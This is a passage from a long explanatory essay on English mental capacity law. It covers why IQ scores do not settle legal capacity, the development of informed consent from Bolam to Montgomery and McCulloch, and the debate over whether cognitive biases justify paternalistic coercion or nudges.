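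Opponents cited coercion, unreliable prognoses and poor safeguards for disabled people, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists had warned about patients with mental illness. Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, notes that 37 Labour MPs who had backed the Bill in June 2025 did not vote for it this time. She suggests that some may have been influenced by the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted better social and end-of-life care first. A patient who asks to die because she cannot get decent care may pass even the strictest test of capacity.

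## Why measured intelligence does not settle legal capacity

In the antibiotics example, Mrs Hall's ability to decide had an invented score of 60 out of 100. The nearest real score psychologists have is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. An IQ test includes tasks such as defining words, repeating strings of digits and completing patterns. The examiner compares the person's result with those of a large sample of people of the same age. The scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score below 70.

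An IQ is therefore a rank within a population. Suppose that Sam, a young man with a learning disability, has an IQ of 62. Only about six people in a thousand score that low or lower. But a nurse can't tell from his score whether Sam understands that she wants to take blood from his arm and that he may say no. She needs to know how much understanding the decision takes and whether Sam has that much, which he may despite his low rank.

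Sam's rank can also change even if his abilities stay the same. Average performance on IQ tests rose in many countries during the twentieth century, so publishers periodically reset the scale, and the same answers then earn a lower score. Sam could lose several points between two editions of a test for this reason alone.

### What the law does with a low score

Under section 2(3) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody can establish that Sam lacks capacity "merely by reference to" a condition he has. His IQ can help to show that he has such a condition. *A visual aid to decision-making for people with intellectual disabilities* (Bailey, Willner and Dymond, 2011) explains that a British diagnosis of learning disability, which other countries call intellectual disability, requires an IQ below 70 and significant difficulties in everyday functioning, both dating from childhood. Since the Supreme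 Court's decision in *JB*, however, the assessor considers whether Sam has an impairment only after finding that he is unable to decide. If he can decide about the blood test, his IQ has no bearing on his right to do so.

IQ examiners must ask everyone the same questions in the same words so that they can compare the scores. Capacity assessors, by contrast, must judge Sam under section 3(2) by whether he can understand an explanation suited to him. If he doesn't understand when the nurse reads out a form, she might show him the needle and the tube and say what each is for. He also has to understand only what matters to the decision. That includes why the doctor wants the blood, what will happen, and what might follow if he refuses, but not how a laboratory measures thyroid hormone.

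### Consenting to a blood test

*The capacity of people with a 'mental disability'* (Wong, Clare and colleagues, 2000) examined the decision whether to have a blood test in 82 adults whose doctors had advised one. The 20 people with a learning disability had an average verbal IQ of about 60, and the 21 with dementia were, on average, at least moderately impaired. Another 21 had schizophrenia or a closely related illness, and the remaining 20 were patients at an ordinary blood-test clinic.

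The researchers wrote an information sheet about a blood test in language simpler than a tabloid newspaper's. It covered the test's purpose, what would happen, the risks of having or refusing it, and the person's freedom to choose. A psychiatrist first asked each person what they already knew, then read the sheet aloud and asked them to explain it in their own words. Anyone who had not yet shown capacity went through it again one point at a time, and then had only to say whether various statements matched the sheet. The researchers also asked everyone to act out the test, choosing the equipment from a set that included irrelevant items.

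| Group | People | Judged to have capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clinic patients | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Schizophrenia or related illness | 21 | 19 (90%) |
| Learning disability | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Dementia | 21 | 7 (33%) |

An official who inferred incapacity from a learning disability would have been wrong about 13 people out of 20. Even among those with dementia, a third could make this decision.

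Hearing the sheet helped most. Nine people who had not shown capacity from what they already knew did so afterwards, including three with a learning disability and one of the ordinary clinic patients. But the improvement in the learning disability group was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Going through the points separately and doing the matching exercise each helped one person in that group and set another back. The repetition confused some people. People with dementia gained nothing from the sheet or its simpler versions. In each of the three groups with a disability or illness, however, one person could show an understanding of the procedure only by acting it out, and would have failed an assessment that relied on speech.

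Whether to have a blood test is an easy decision. All but one participant had had one before, and the researchers excluded tests with grave implications, such as HIV tests. Sam might be able to make this decision but not one about heart surgery. Even for a blood test, the three groups found the risks of refusing hardest to understand, and a patient who wants to refuse especially needs to understand those risks.

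### Money, practice and weighing

For *Capacity to make financial decisions among people with mild intellectual disabilities* (2005), Suto, Clare and colleagues interviewed three groups about stories in which someone had to make a financial decision: 30 people with mild intellectual disabilities (average IQ 62), 16 people from the general population (average 102) and 14 "very able" people (average 124). The people with intellectual disabilities generally did worse, but there was no clear gap between them and the others, and many could make at least some financial decisions. All three groups had the most trouble with understanding the information and reasoning with it.

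A companion paper, *The relationships among three factors affecting the financial decision-making abilities* (2005), also by Suto, Clare and colleagues, examined what was associated with better financial decisions among 30 adults with mild intellectual disabilities. IQ was directly related to how well they understood basic ideas about money. That understanding was strongly related to how many decisions they made in everyday life, which was strongly related to how well they made financial decisions. The researchers concluded that intelligence had only an indirect role, and that basic education and everyday practice were crucial. The correlations cannot show which came first. Practice may improve people's decisions, or relatives may leave more decisions to those who already decide well.

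Another possible explanation for poor decisions is weakness in executive functioning, the mental skills used to plan, resist impulses, change approach and keep several things in mind. Willner, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the ability of people with intellectual disabilities*, gave two decision tasks to 20 people who attended day services, with an average IQ of 59, and to 10 staff. In one task, participants chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. The other used stories about financial choices. Performance on both tasks was more closely related to executive functioning than to IQ. The people who attended the services mostly relied on a single piece of information, such as how soon the money would come, and rarely seemed to weigh it against others.

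Bailey and her co-authors then tried to make weighing easier. They recruited 24 people with an average IQ of about 60 and taught half of them to represent each option's advantages with green bars and its disadvantages with red ones. A bigger advantage got a longer bar, and the rule was to "choose the greenest". In the financial stories, people using the bars gave at least two kinds of reason for their choice in 58% of cases during the first two training sessions and 77% during the last two. The untrained group did so in only 4%. Without the bars, the trained group lost its improvement on the financial stories but kept most of its gain on the simpler task of choosing money now or later. Some weeks later, the trained group got the bars back, regained the lost improvement, and used the bars equally well for decisions in their own lives.

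That is a large effect, but legal capacity doesn't depend on how many reasons a person gives. The untrained participants had already named advantages and disadvantages earlier in the interview, so they may have weighed them without saying so. RC, the prisoner whose faith forbade blood transfusions, would have scored badly on this measure because he had one overriding reason, yet the court found that he had capacity. Participants occasionally changed the bars to fit their choice when they saw that the bars favoured an option they didn't want. Bailey and colleagues also suggest using the bars in therapy to encourage people to adopt more conventional values. An assessor who did that would go beyond helping Sam to decide.

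### How well scores predict capacity

None of these findings shows that IQ is irrelevant. In the study with the coloured bars, IQs within each group had a standard deviation of only about five points, a third of that in the general population. When people's IQs are this similar, IQ can hardly explain why some do better than others. Executive functioning was not a powerful predictor either. Before training, its correlation with the quality of reasoning about money was 0.44, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

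A later study, *The Predictive Validity of the MoCA-LD for Assessing Mental Capacity*, used the records of 63 patients at an English hospital for people with intellectual disabilities to compare cognitive test scores with psychiatrists' assessments of capacity. The psychiatrists had found that 24 patients had capacity to decide about their medical treatment and 39 did not. The scores came from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a test lasting 10 to 15 minutes, from which the researchers used eight items suited to people with intellectual disabilities. The test measures general cognitive ability, though it is not an IQ test. The score accounted for roughly 31% of the variation in the psychiatrists' findings.

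The best cut-off, 13 points, classified 73% of the patients correctly. It misclassified 7 of the 24 patients who had capacity and 10 of the 39 who did not. Assuming that every patient lacked capacity would have been right 62% of the time. The researchers also chose the cut-off to fit these same patients, so it would probably be less accurate with new ones. They also had to treat the psychiatrists' findings as correct, and if the psychiatrists were influenced by how clever a patient seemed, the test would look more accurate than it is.

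Willner and his colleagues found that executive functioning predicted capacity by itself, but the researchers did not. They had too few patients to settle the question, since they estimated that they needed at least 125. They recommend the test as one piece of evidence and warn against using it alone.

### High intelligence without capacity

Suppose a mathematics professor with an IQ of 145 is having a manic episode, a period of abnormally high energy and confidence. She wants to sell her house this week and put the money into a company she thought of last night. She knows what the house is worth and can explain what would happen if the company failed. But she cannot treat failure as something that might happen to her, and she has a quick answer to every doubt her husband raises. If the mania prevents her from using or weighing that information, she lacks capacity to sell the house, at least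 for now.

Overconfidence alone would not show that the professor lacks capacity, because many healthy people have lost their homes by ignoring good advice about a business. An assessor would need evidence that the illness had changed how she decides. Such evidence might be that she has always been careful with money, has hardly slept for four days, and cannot stay on the subject of losing the house long enough to discuss it.

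A delusion can mislead someone whose reasoning is otherwise sound, as it did the woman who believed her blood was evil. A higher IQ might have made her better at defending that belief.

Some people with damage to the front of the brain do well on intelligence tests but manage their daily lives very badly, which clinicians sometimes call the frontal lobe paradox. During a test, the examiner sets each problem, keeps the room quiet and tells the person when to start. At home, a man with this kind of injury has to notice problems for himself and stop himself from acting on impulse. A capacity interview can be as orderly as an IQ test, so he may explain clearly how he would deal with a pushy salesman and then sign a contract with one the next day. An assessor who relied on the interview alone would miss this, so she should also ask people who see him make decisions. Their accounts may show that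 he cannot use what he knows when he needs it, or only that he spends his money foolishly.

Wong and colleagues provide a little evidence that a person can understand information without being able to use it to make a decision. Among the people with schizophrenia or a related illness, those with and without capacity differed significantly only in whether they could base a decision on the information. But only two people in that group lacked capacity, and the researchers did not measure the group's IQ.

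Section 2(3) prevents an assessor from finding that Sam lacks capacity merely because of his diagnosis, but no matching rule prevents her from being too impressed by the professor. Both benefit from the presumption of capacity, though people are less likely to question the capacity of someone who talks like a professor.

### Likely failure is not proof

People with lower cognitive ability do find decisions harder on average. Fusinska-Korpik and Gacek (2024), in *Decision-making regarding social situations in people with intellectual disability*, compared 80 vocational students with mild intellectual disabilities with 80 students of similar age at mainstream vocational schools. The students with disabilities scored lower at every stage of decision-making. Severity matters too. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* cites research in which people with mild intellectual disabilities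 understood and reasoned about a hypothetical medical trial more easily than people with moderate ones.

Dunlop and Savulescu (2015) claim in *Distributive justice and cognitive enhancement in lower, normal intelligence* that IQ is closely related to many of the things that determine well-being, and that a score of 75 is the most important threshold in modern life. They use this to argue for giving people with low but normal intelligence access to drugs that improve thinking. If they are right about how lives tend to go, that is a reason to offer such people help, but it does not show that someone with an IQ of 74 cannot decide about a blood test.

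A court decides capacity on the balance of probabilities, so an IQ score alone might seem enough to prove that someone lacks it. Suppose research showed that nine out of ten people with an IQ below 55 could not decide whether to accept a complicated settlement over an inheritance. A woman with a score of 52 would then probably lack capacity to make that decision.

Section 2(3) rules this out, with good reason. An assessor can go through the settlement with the woman and see what she makes of it. That is far better evidence about her than a figure for people with similar scores. She is also entitled to help before anyone treats her as unable to decide, and the figure may come from people who had no such help. If the score settled the matter, the one person in ten who could decide would have no way to show it. For someone with a very profound disability, the meeting may only confirm what everyone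 expected, but then it need not take long.

A low IQ score can still be a good reason to check whether Sam understands a complicated contract, and to explain it more carefully from the start. Suto, Clare and Holland (2005), in *Maximising Capacity to Make Financial Decisions*, treat an assessment as the starting point for building on a person's strengths and addressing weaknesses, because capacity can change. If practice improves financial decisions, a council that took over Sam's bank account because of his IQ could leave him worse at managing money, and his lack of skill might later look like proof that the council had been right.

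## Informed consent: why experts must defer to laypeople

Mr Reid's doctor knows far more about blood infections than he does, but she cannot give him the tablets unless he agrees. Before he decides, she must tell him what he needs to know about them. This requirement, called informed consent, is the clearest case in which the law binds an expert to the decision of someone who knows much less. Patients could refuse treatment long before they had much right to be told about it. For decades, English courts let the medical profession decide how much doctors should tell patients.

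### From medical custom to the patient's own question

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. This makes sense for surgical technique, where good surgeons disagree and a judge is not qualified to choose between them. But *Bolam* also applied to advice, so a doctor who did not mention a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would not have mentioned it either.

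In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords returned to the subject of medical advice, and the judges disagreed. Lord Diplock would have applied the *Bolam* test to everything a doctor says. He thought that mentioning risks could only deter a patient from treatment that the doctor believed he needed. He accepted that a judge, as "a highly educated man of experience", would want to know the risks, but he thought such a man could ask about them. Lord Bridge mostly agreed, but he thought a court could step in if a risk, such as a 10% chance of a stroke, was so serious that no prudent doctor would hide it. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide and concluded that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant.

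American law had already moved this way. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. judged disclosure by what a patient would need to know to make the decision, not by what doctors customarily said. The highest courts of Canada and Australia adopted similar rules in 1980 and 1992. In the Australian case, the patient was already blind in one eye, and her treatment put the other at risk. The court added that doctors must also disclose a risk if they should realise that this particular patient would care about it, even if most people would not.

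### The risk that Mrs Montgomery did not hear about

The UK Supreme Court finally adopted Lord Scarman's approach, with the Australian addition, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to give babies broad shoulders. For diabetic mothers, the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders stick, was 9 to 10%. Lasting harm to the baby was much rarer. According to the evidence, the risk of nerve damage to the arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from lack of oxygen was under 0.1%.

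Her obstetrician, Dr Dina McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia. Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. Dr McLellan told the court that if she raised the subject, every diabetic patient would want a caesarean, which she believed was "not in the maternal interests".

She also made a mistake within her own expertise. She had decided to offer a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, and her estimate was 3.9. But that estimate was for 38 weeks, and she had already arranged to induce labour at 38 weeks and five days. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. His shoulder stuck, and he was delivered 12 minutes after his head appeared. He was left with cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs. A planned caesarean would have spared him any injury.

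Two Scottish courts rejected the claim because expert witnesses supported Dr McLellan's silence and the judges held that expressing a general worry did not count as asking a question. The UK Supreme Court overturned their decisions, and Mrs Montgomery received £5.25 million after what New Law Journal's *End of "medical paternalism"* (2015) called a 16-year legal fight.

Under the ruling, doctors must take reasonable care to make sure that a patient knows the material risks of the treatment they recommend, and knows of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The probability of a risk does not by itself determine whether it is material. The duty applies even if the patient doesn't ask, because the patients who know least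 are the least able to ask.

A doctor may stay silent about risks if the patient doesn't want to hear about them, if she needs urgent treatment and cannot decide, or if the information would seriously harm her health. The UK Supreme Court warned doctors not to use this last exception merely because a patient might choose badly. Section 1(4) of the Mental Capacity Act similarly says that a person must not be treated as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise.

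### Who decides what is on the menu

A patient's right to hear about reasonable alternatives depends on who decides which ones are reasonable. Neil McCulloch, 39, went into hospital twice in spring 2012 with severe chest pain. The likely cause was pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and fluid had collected there. When the cardiologist Dr Labinjoh saw him on 3 April, he told her he had no pain, and the diagnosis was still uncertain. She did not suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. He went home on 6 April and died the next day.

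One expert witness said that cardiologists usually prescribe these drugs even to patients without pain, because the drugs reduce the fluid. Another saw no benefit unless the patient was in pain, and thought Mr McCulloch's stomach trouble was a reason not to prescribe them. The trial judge thought both opinions reasonable. The family argued that Mr McCulloch should therefore have been told about the drug and left to make up his own mind. They said that a doctor's view of what is suitable contains a value judgement that the patient may disagree with.

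The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). It gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would support. If the patient's doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, she need not mention the other six. She must explain all four, including those she does not recommend, and the option of no treatment if that is also reasonable. The *Bolam* test therefore still determines which treatment options a doctor must disclose, although it no longer applies to the disclosure of risks.

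The justices argued on practical grounds that a doctor should not have to present a treatment she considers wrong for the patient, that a long list of options might confuse the patient, and that fear of being sued might lead doctors to mention everything. These reasons are convincing when a treatment is useless or dangerous, but weaker when competent doctors disagree about it, as they did about ibuprofen. Yet the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor may leave out an option even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer it. In *Montgomery*, the court had criticised the *Bolam* test for allowing disclosure to vary with how much respect individual doctors had for their patients, but the same attitudes can influence what a doctor calls reasonable. Under the later ruling, Mrs Montgomery might have lost if a responsible body of medical opinion had denied that a caesarean was a reasonable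 alternative.

### What each side knows

The usual justification for making doctors defer is that the doctor knows how likely each outcome is, while the patient knows how much each one matters to her. An example with invented figures shows why the decision needs both. Suppose a knee operation has an 80% chance of ending a patient's pain and a 20% chance of leaving the joint permanently stiff. If she gives a painless knee 100 points and a stiff one 0, the operation is worth 80 points to her on average, which she can compare with the score she gives her present knee. A retired clerk who gives hers 50 would do better to have the operation. A gardener who kneels all day, and for whom stiffness would be far worse than pain, might give hers 90 and should refuse.

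The surgeon could not learn from medical training whether his patient's number is 50 or 90. The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor cannot form an objective medical view of how to weigh length of life against its quality, or appearance against relief from pain. Even the words used to describe a probability can hide a value judgement. In a 2003 case about a 1% risk that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause brain damage, Lord Justice Sedley said that a chance that seems insubstantial to a doctor may seem substantial and grave to the mother.

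But the division of labour alone does not show that the patient should make the final decision, since she could tell the surgeon how much each outcome matters to her and let him work out the best option. One reason to let her decide is that probabilities are easier to pass on than values. A surgeon can state the chance of stiffness in one sentence, but a patient may never have put into words what kneeling in her garden means to her. Lord Scarman added that she may have aims she reasonably keeps from her doctor. A surgeon who had to guess at these would probably use his own preferences instead, as Dr McLellan may have done. Lady Hale, who wrote a separate judgment in Mrs Montgomery's case, thought the doctor's reason for silence looked less like a medical opinion than a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable.

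The justification is weaker if the expert also knows more about how the patient will feel. Suppose Mr Lowe could end years of bowel pain with an operation that would leave him with a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that empties into a bag. He refuses because he is sure the bag would make him miserable. His surgeon has followed 200 patients who said the same before their operations, and 180 of them were glad a year later they had gone ahead. She can also pick out most of the other 20 in advance, and Mr Lowe is nothing like them.

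Her forecast is one more probability, so she can tell him about it. If he then changes his mind, he was making a mistake by his own standards, and she has corrected it without overruling him. He may also have good reason to doubt the forecast, because all 200 of her patients agreed to the operation despite their fears, and people who refuse might adapt less well.

Suppose the patient believes the surgeon and still refuses. He might say that he doesn't want to become someone who is content with a bag, just as an ambitious person might not want to be happy in an undemanding job. He then cares about something besides later satisfaction, and her skill at predicting satisfaction doesn't tell her how much that other thing matters. But if all he wants is to be satisfied in a year, she knows better than he does both what will happen and whether it will suit him. The division of labour then gives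 her no reason to defer to him. Her reason would have to be his equal standing, the value of his choosing for himself, or the danger of giving surgeons the power to overrule patients.

### How much patients understand

The division of labour also assumes that the patient understands the doctor's information. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that questioned people who had agreed to join a clinical trial or whose children were in one. The share who understood the risks ranged from 7% in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali to 100% in a group who could look up the answers in the consent form. The share who understood that treatments were assigned at random ranged from 10% to 96%. In an Argentine study, 51% of participants rated their own knowledge as high, but only 14% scored high when tested.

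Averages from a larger group of studies are less alarming. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) estimated that 67% of participants understood the potential risks and side effects, although only 55% could name at least one. About 76% knew that they could leave the trial at any time.

Some of these questionnaires test memory as much as understanding. One Canadian study questioned people two months to five years after they had consented, by which time a patient may have forgotten a risk that she took seriously on the day. Under the Mental Capacity Act, Mrs Hall only has to retain information long enough to decide. Trials also involve ideas such as placebos, which a patient having her knee repaired can ignore. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska nevertheless doubt that ordinary patients understand more than trial participants, because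 doctors probably explain trials more carefully than routine treatment. A survey at a cancer centre, *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, gives their view some support. The patients felt well informed, but a substantial proportion could not properly state their diagnosis or the aims of their treatment.

Poor understanding is sometimes the hospital's fault. *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients* found signed forms for almost every patient at a hospital in Lahore, but only 8% had received any information about the risks. Better materials can help. In a British project included in the systematic review *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, forms written for particular orthopaedic operations raised understanding from under 60% to over 80%. However, a form for prostate surgery did not change patients' estimates of the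 risk of complications. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a randomised trial of online consent for research, 86% of those who consented scored at least five out of seven on a test of understanding, and people who read only the text did as well as those who also watched a video.

### Consent as a fiction and consent as a veto

One could conclude from these findings that informed consent is a fiction. If consent justifies treatment because the patient has weighed the risks, it cannot justify treating a patient who could not name any. *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* notes that obtaining consent often amounts to reciting the written form. A sceptic might add that the doctor really makes the decision, and that the signature only makes it look like the patient's.

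Capacity depends on what a person is *able* to understand with suitable help, so the low scores do not show that these patients lack it. Consent also works as a veto, so the scores do not make it pointless either. To use a veto, a patient mainly needs to know that someone proposes to do something to her body and that she may say no. The studies suggest that people understand points like these relatively well. In the eight studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska list on the freedom to withdraw, at least 63% of participants understood it. Many still did not, and patients who don't know they can refuse can make little use of a veto.

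The duty to inform also restrains doctors, even if their patients later forget what they were told. The UK Supreme Court thought a legal obligation was needed to make even doctors who are hurried or poor at communicating stop and talk. A doctor who must explain her recommendation needs reasons she is willing to give the patient. Dr McLellan could follow her policy on caesareans only by not telling the women it affected.

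Mrs Montgomery's case also shows that a veto is of little use to a patient who lacks information. She could have refused a vaginal birth, and the hospital would have given her a caesarean if she had asked, but she did not ask because nobody had told her why she might want one. Poor understanding is therefore a serious failing even if the patient can still refuse treatment. It may also lead her to refuse something she would have wanted had she understood it.

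The right to refuse treatment does not help patients consider treatments that their doctor leaves out. Mr McCulloch could have refused anything his doctors proposed, but he had no reason to ask Dr Labinjoh for ibuprofen, because nobody had told him that some cardiologists would have prescribed it.

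## Whether cognitive biases justify coercion

Information helps a person only if she can apply it to herself. Many smokers know how dangerous smoking is, but some believe they are less likely to get lung cancer than the average non-smoker, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in The New York Review of Books in 2013. Psychologists call such a predictable error a cognitive bias. Capacity law mostly ignores these biases because healthy people have them too. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that the state should use force to protect people from the worst of these biases. She would ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portions and restrict how much debt a person can take on.

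### Conly's argument

Conly starts from the claim that people often choose bad ways of achieving goals they really have. In one of her examples, staff tend to stay in a pension scheme if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out, but tend not to join if they have to ask, even though joining is easy and almost everyone wants enough to live on in retirement. She puts this down to procrastination, since the staff have nothing against joining.

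She then argues that teaching people about their biases seldom rids them of those biases. A biased judgement can feel as certain as a sound one, so nobody can reliably tell when to distrust her own. People often learn from experience too late, as when a smoker is diagnosed with cancer. About 20% of American adults still smoked when Conly wrote, despite decades of warnings. The rate has since fallen by about half without a ban, which weakens her example, although taxes, smoke-free laws and vaping may have contributed more to the fall than education did.

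Conly considers coercion justified when it serves people's own long-term ends, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks (including the frustration of people who lose an option), and it is the most efficient measure available. In her view, New York City's ban on artificial trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008, meets all four conditions. Trans fats raise the risk of heart disease, which hardly anyone wants. A year-long education campaign had not reduced their use, but the ban cut the share of restaurants using them from 50% to under 2%. Diners lost almost nothing, because nobody has a particular taste for trans fats and cooks can replace them.

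Finally, Conly denies that respect requires leaving people to fail. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, and he won't listen, she would grab his arm. She answers the objection that overruling adults insults them by arguing that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities is not an insult. She adds that the state would not be ranking some citizens below others, since everyone has these biases, including lawmakers.

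This is a good answer to the charge that a paternalist treats other people as her inferiors. It is weaker against Cholbi's complaint about intrusion, because a law that applies to everyone still overrides each person's will. Conly has to say that acting on one's own will is not valuable enough to outweigh serious harm. Someone who disagrees can accept all the psychological findings and still reject her conclusion.

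Conly's argument seems to fit Mr Reid, who enjoys his life but refuses the treatment he needs to stay alive. However, she wants legislators to make general rules, and a law that forced everyone to accept life-saving treatment would also apply to RC, who refused a blood transfusion because of his faith.

Conly would coerce people only about the means to their own ends, so although she loves George Eliot's novels, she would not make anyone read them. But she puts no area of life off limits in principle. She would leave marriages and careers alone only because nobody can predict who will succeed at them and the people held back would lose a great deal. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, sets stricter conditions. He requires strong evidence on every point and the least restrictive measure that works. He also allows interference only if the restricted conduct matters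 little to the person's autonomy, or if the person values it highly but irrationally. This last condition would probably protect RC, unless someone judged his faith irrational.

### Nudges and bans

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler drew a milder conclusion from the same research. In *Nudge* (2008), they proposed arranging choices so that people tend towards the better option but can easily take another. For example, an employer might make a good pension plan the default, or a canteen might put fruit at eye level and fried snacks on the bottom shelf. People with reasons to choose differently can still opt out of the plan or take the snacks.

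Conly objects that a default exploits people's inertia instead of giving them reasons, so it shows no more respect for their judgement than a ban. She also points out that the people who resist a nudge do not always have good reasons, since some just have the strongest cravings. She doubts there is a clear line between discouraging something and forbidding it, because a tax high enough to stop a poor smoker from buying cigarettes has the same effect on him as a ban.

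The choice between a nudge and a ban therefore depends partly on who would opt out, and why.

### £100 today or £130 tomorrow

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Ms Cole counts any payment she has to wait for at 0.7 of its value, however long the wait. Offered £100 today or £130 tomorrow, she compares 100 with 0.7 × 130 = 91 and takes the £100. Offered £100 in 30 days or £130 in 31 days, she has to wait either way, so she compares 70 with 91 and prefers the £130. If she can choose again on day 30, she will switch to the £100. She would wait the extra day only if the later payment were more than about £143 (100 ÷ 0.7).

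It is unclear which preference is really Ms Cole's. Thaler and Sunstein distinguish a person's "planner", who decides before temptation arises, from her "doer", who decides in the middle of it. Conly wants laws that let the planner's preference prevail. On that view, Ms Cole really prefers the £130, because she prefers it on each of the thirty days before the money is due, and by switching she gives up £30 to avoid one day's wait.

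But her inconsistency shows only that her two preferences conflict. Taking the £100 both times would also be consistent. She may also know something on the day that she could not have known a month earlier, such as that her landlord will evict her that night unless she finds £100.

A legislator would need to know how many people are in that position. Suppose 1,000 people would take £100 today, and a law makes them all wait for the £130. People who are merely impatient gain £30 each, while those who urgently need the money lose the equivalent of £150 each. Alternatively, the law could make waiting the default but let anyone ask for the money today. Suppose half of the impatient people accept the default and everyone in urgent need opts out.

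| Invented figures, per 1,000 people | 200 in urgent need | 50 in urgent need |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect of the ban | −£6,000 | +£21,000 |
| Net effect of the default | +£12,000 | +£14,250 |

The ban does better where nearly everyone who picks the bad option is making a mistake, as with trans fats. Where a substantial minority have good reasons to pick it, the ban can do more harm than doing nothing. In this example, the default never hurts the people in need, but how much it helps the others depends on how many of them accept it.

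### How well nudges work

Real nudges usually change far fewer decisions than that. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Roughly speaking, a randomly chosen nudged person would do better than a randomly chosen un-nudged person about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge did nothing.

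Journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect, so an average of published trials tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their corrected average was 0.04, which lowers the 62% to 51%, and the data were compatible with no average effect. The studies varied so much that some kinds of nudge may still work well.

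DellaVigna and Linos avoided most of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining the full records of two American units that run trials for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. They attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The units seldom tested defaults, which are among the stronger nudges, so 1.4 points may underestimate the effect of a default in a pension scheme.

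If only 1.4% of the 800 impatient people in the first column of the table accepted the default, 11 would wait, and the total gain would be about £340. These findings support Conly's claim that nudges leave most people where they were. But the ban in that column would still do harm, because a ban costs just as much when nudges are weak. Each ban needs its own evidence. New York had some evidence for its ban on trans fats, whereas Sunstein expects a cigarette ban to be hard to enforce and to create a black market.

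### Whether the biases are errors

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks researchers often mistake sensible behaviour for bias. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he discusses patients who are more willing to have an operation if the doctor says that 90% survive than if she says that 10% die. The two statements are logically equivalent, but a doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that she recommends the operation, and a patient may be wise to take the hint.

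Gigerenzer has also defended drivers who think they are better than average. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one, and nine out of ten drivers are better than average. This defence doesn't apply to a study that Sunstein cites, in which over 80% of drivers believed they were safer and more skilful than the median driver, because at most half of drivers can be better than the median.

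Where people do make mistakes, Gigerenzer thinks better teaching can often correct them. He asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, and 21% chose the right answer. After he taught them to think in counts of women rather than percentages, 87% did. That is good evidence against giving up on education, at least where people misunderstand numbers. It is less relevant to the pension example, where staff know what they should do but put it off.

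The economist Robert Sugden accepts that people choose inconsistently but denies that they must have a true preference behind those choices. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Behavioural economists tend to imagine a rational person inside her who has a settled preference and would act on it if nothing distorted her choice. Sugden sees no reason to believe in this inner person. If he is right, a paternalist who moves the fruit to the front may be giving the customer a preference rather than uncovering one.

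Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), add that even if true preferences exist, officials seldom know enough to act on them. To correct Ms Cole's choice, an official would have to know that her weight of 0.7 is a bias and not a response to her circumstances. He would also have to know how strong the bias is, whether another bias offsets it, and what she already does to control it. Someone who underestimates her chance of illness may also worry too much about being poor in old age, and correcting only one of these errors could make her decisions about saving worse.

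Sunstein has a similar doubt about Conly's distinction between means and ends. People who keep putting off a diet may care more about good meals than about losing weight, so they may not be failing to pursue their own goals.

These criticisms are strongest when the only evidence of error is that a person's preferences conflict, as Ms Cole's do, and much weaker when the person has a false belief that they would want corrected. A smoker who thinks he is less likely to get lung cancer than a non-smoker is factually wrong, and an official can recognise that without a theory of his true preferences. But the official still doesn't know whether the smoker would stop if he knew the truth.

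### When regulators have biases too

The economist Edward Glaeser argued in 2006 that legislators would look after people less well than people look after themselves. In Conly's account of his argument, a shopper has more to gain from getting her own purchases right than a legislator does from getting them right for her. She also has more reason to shop carefully than to vote carefully, and lobbyists can influence a small number of legislators more easily than the whole public.

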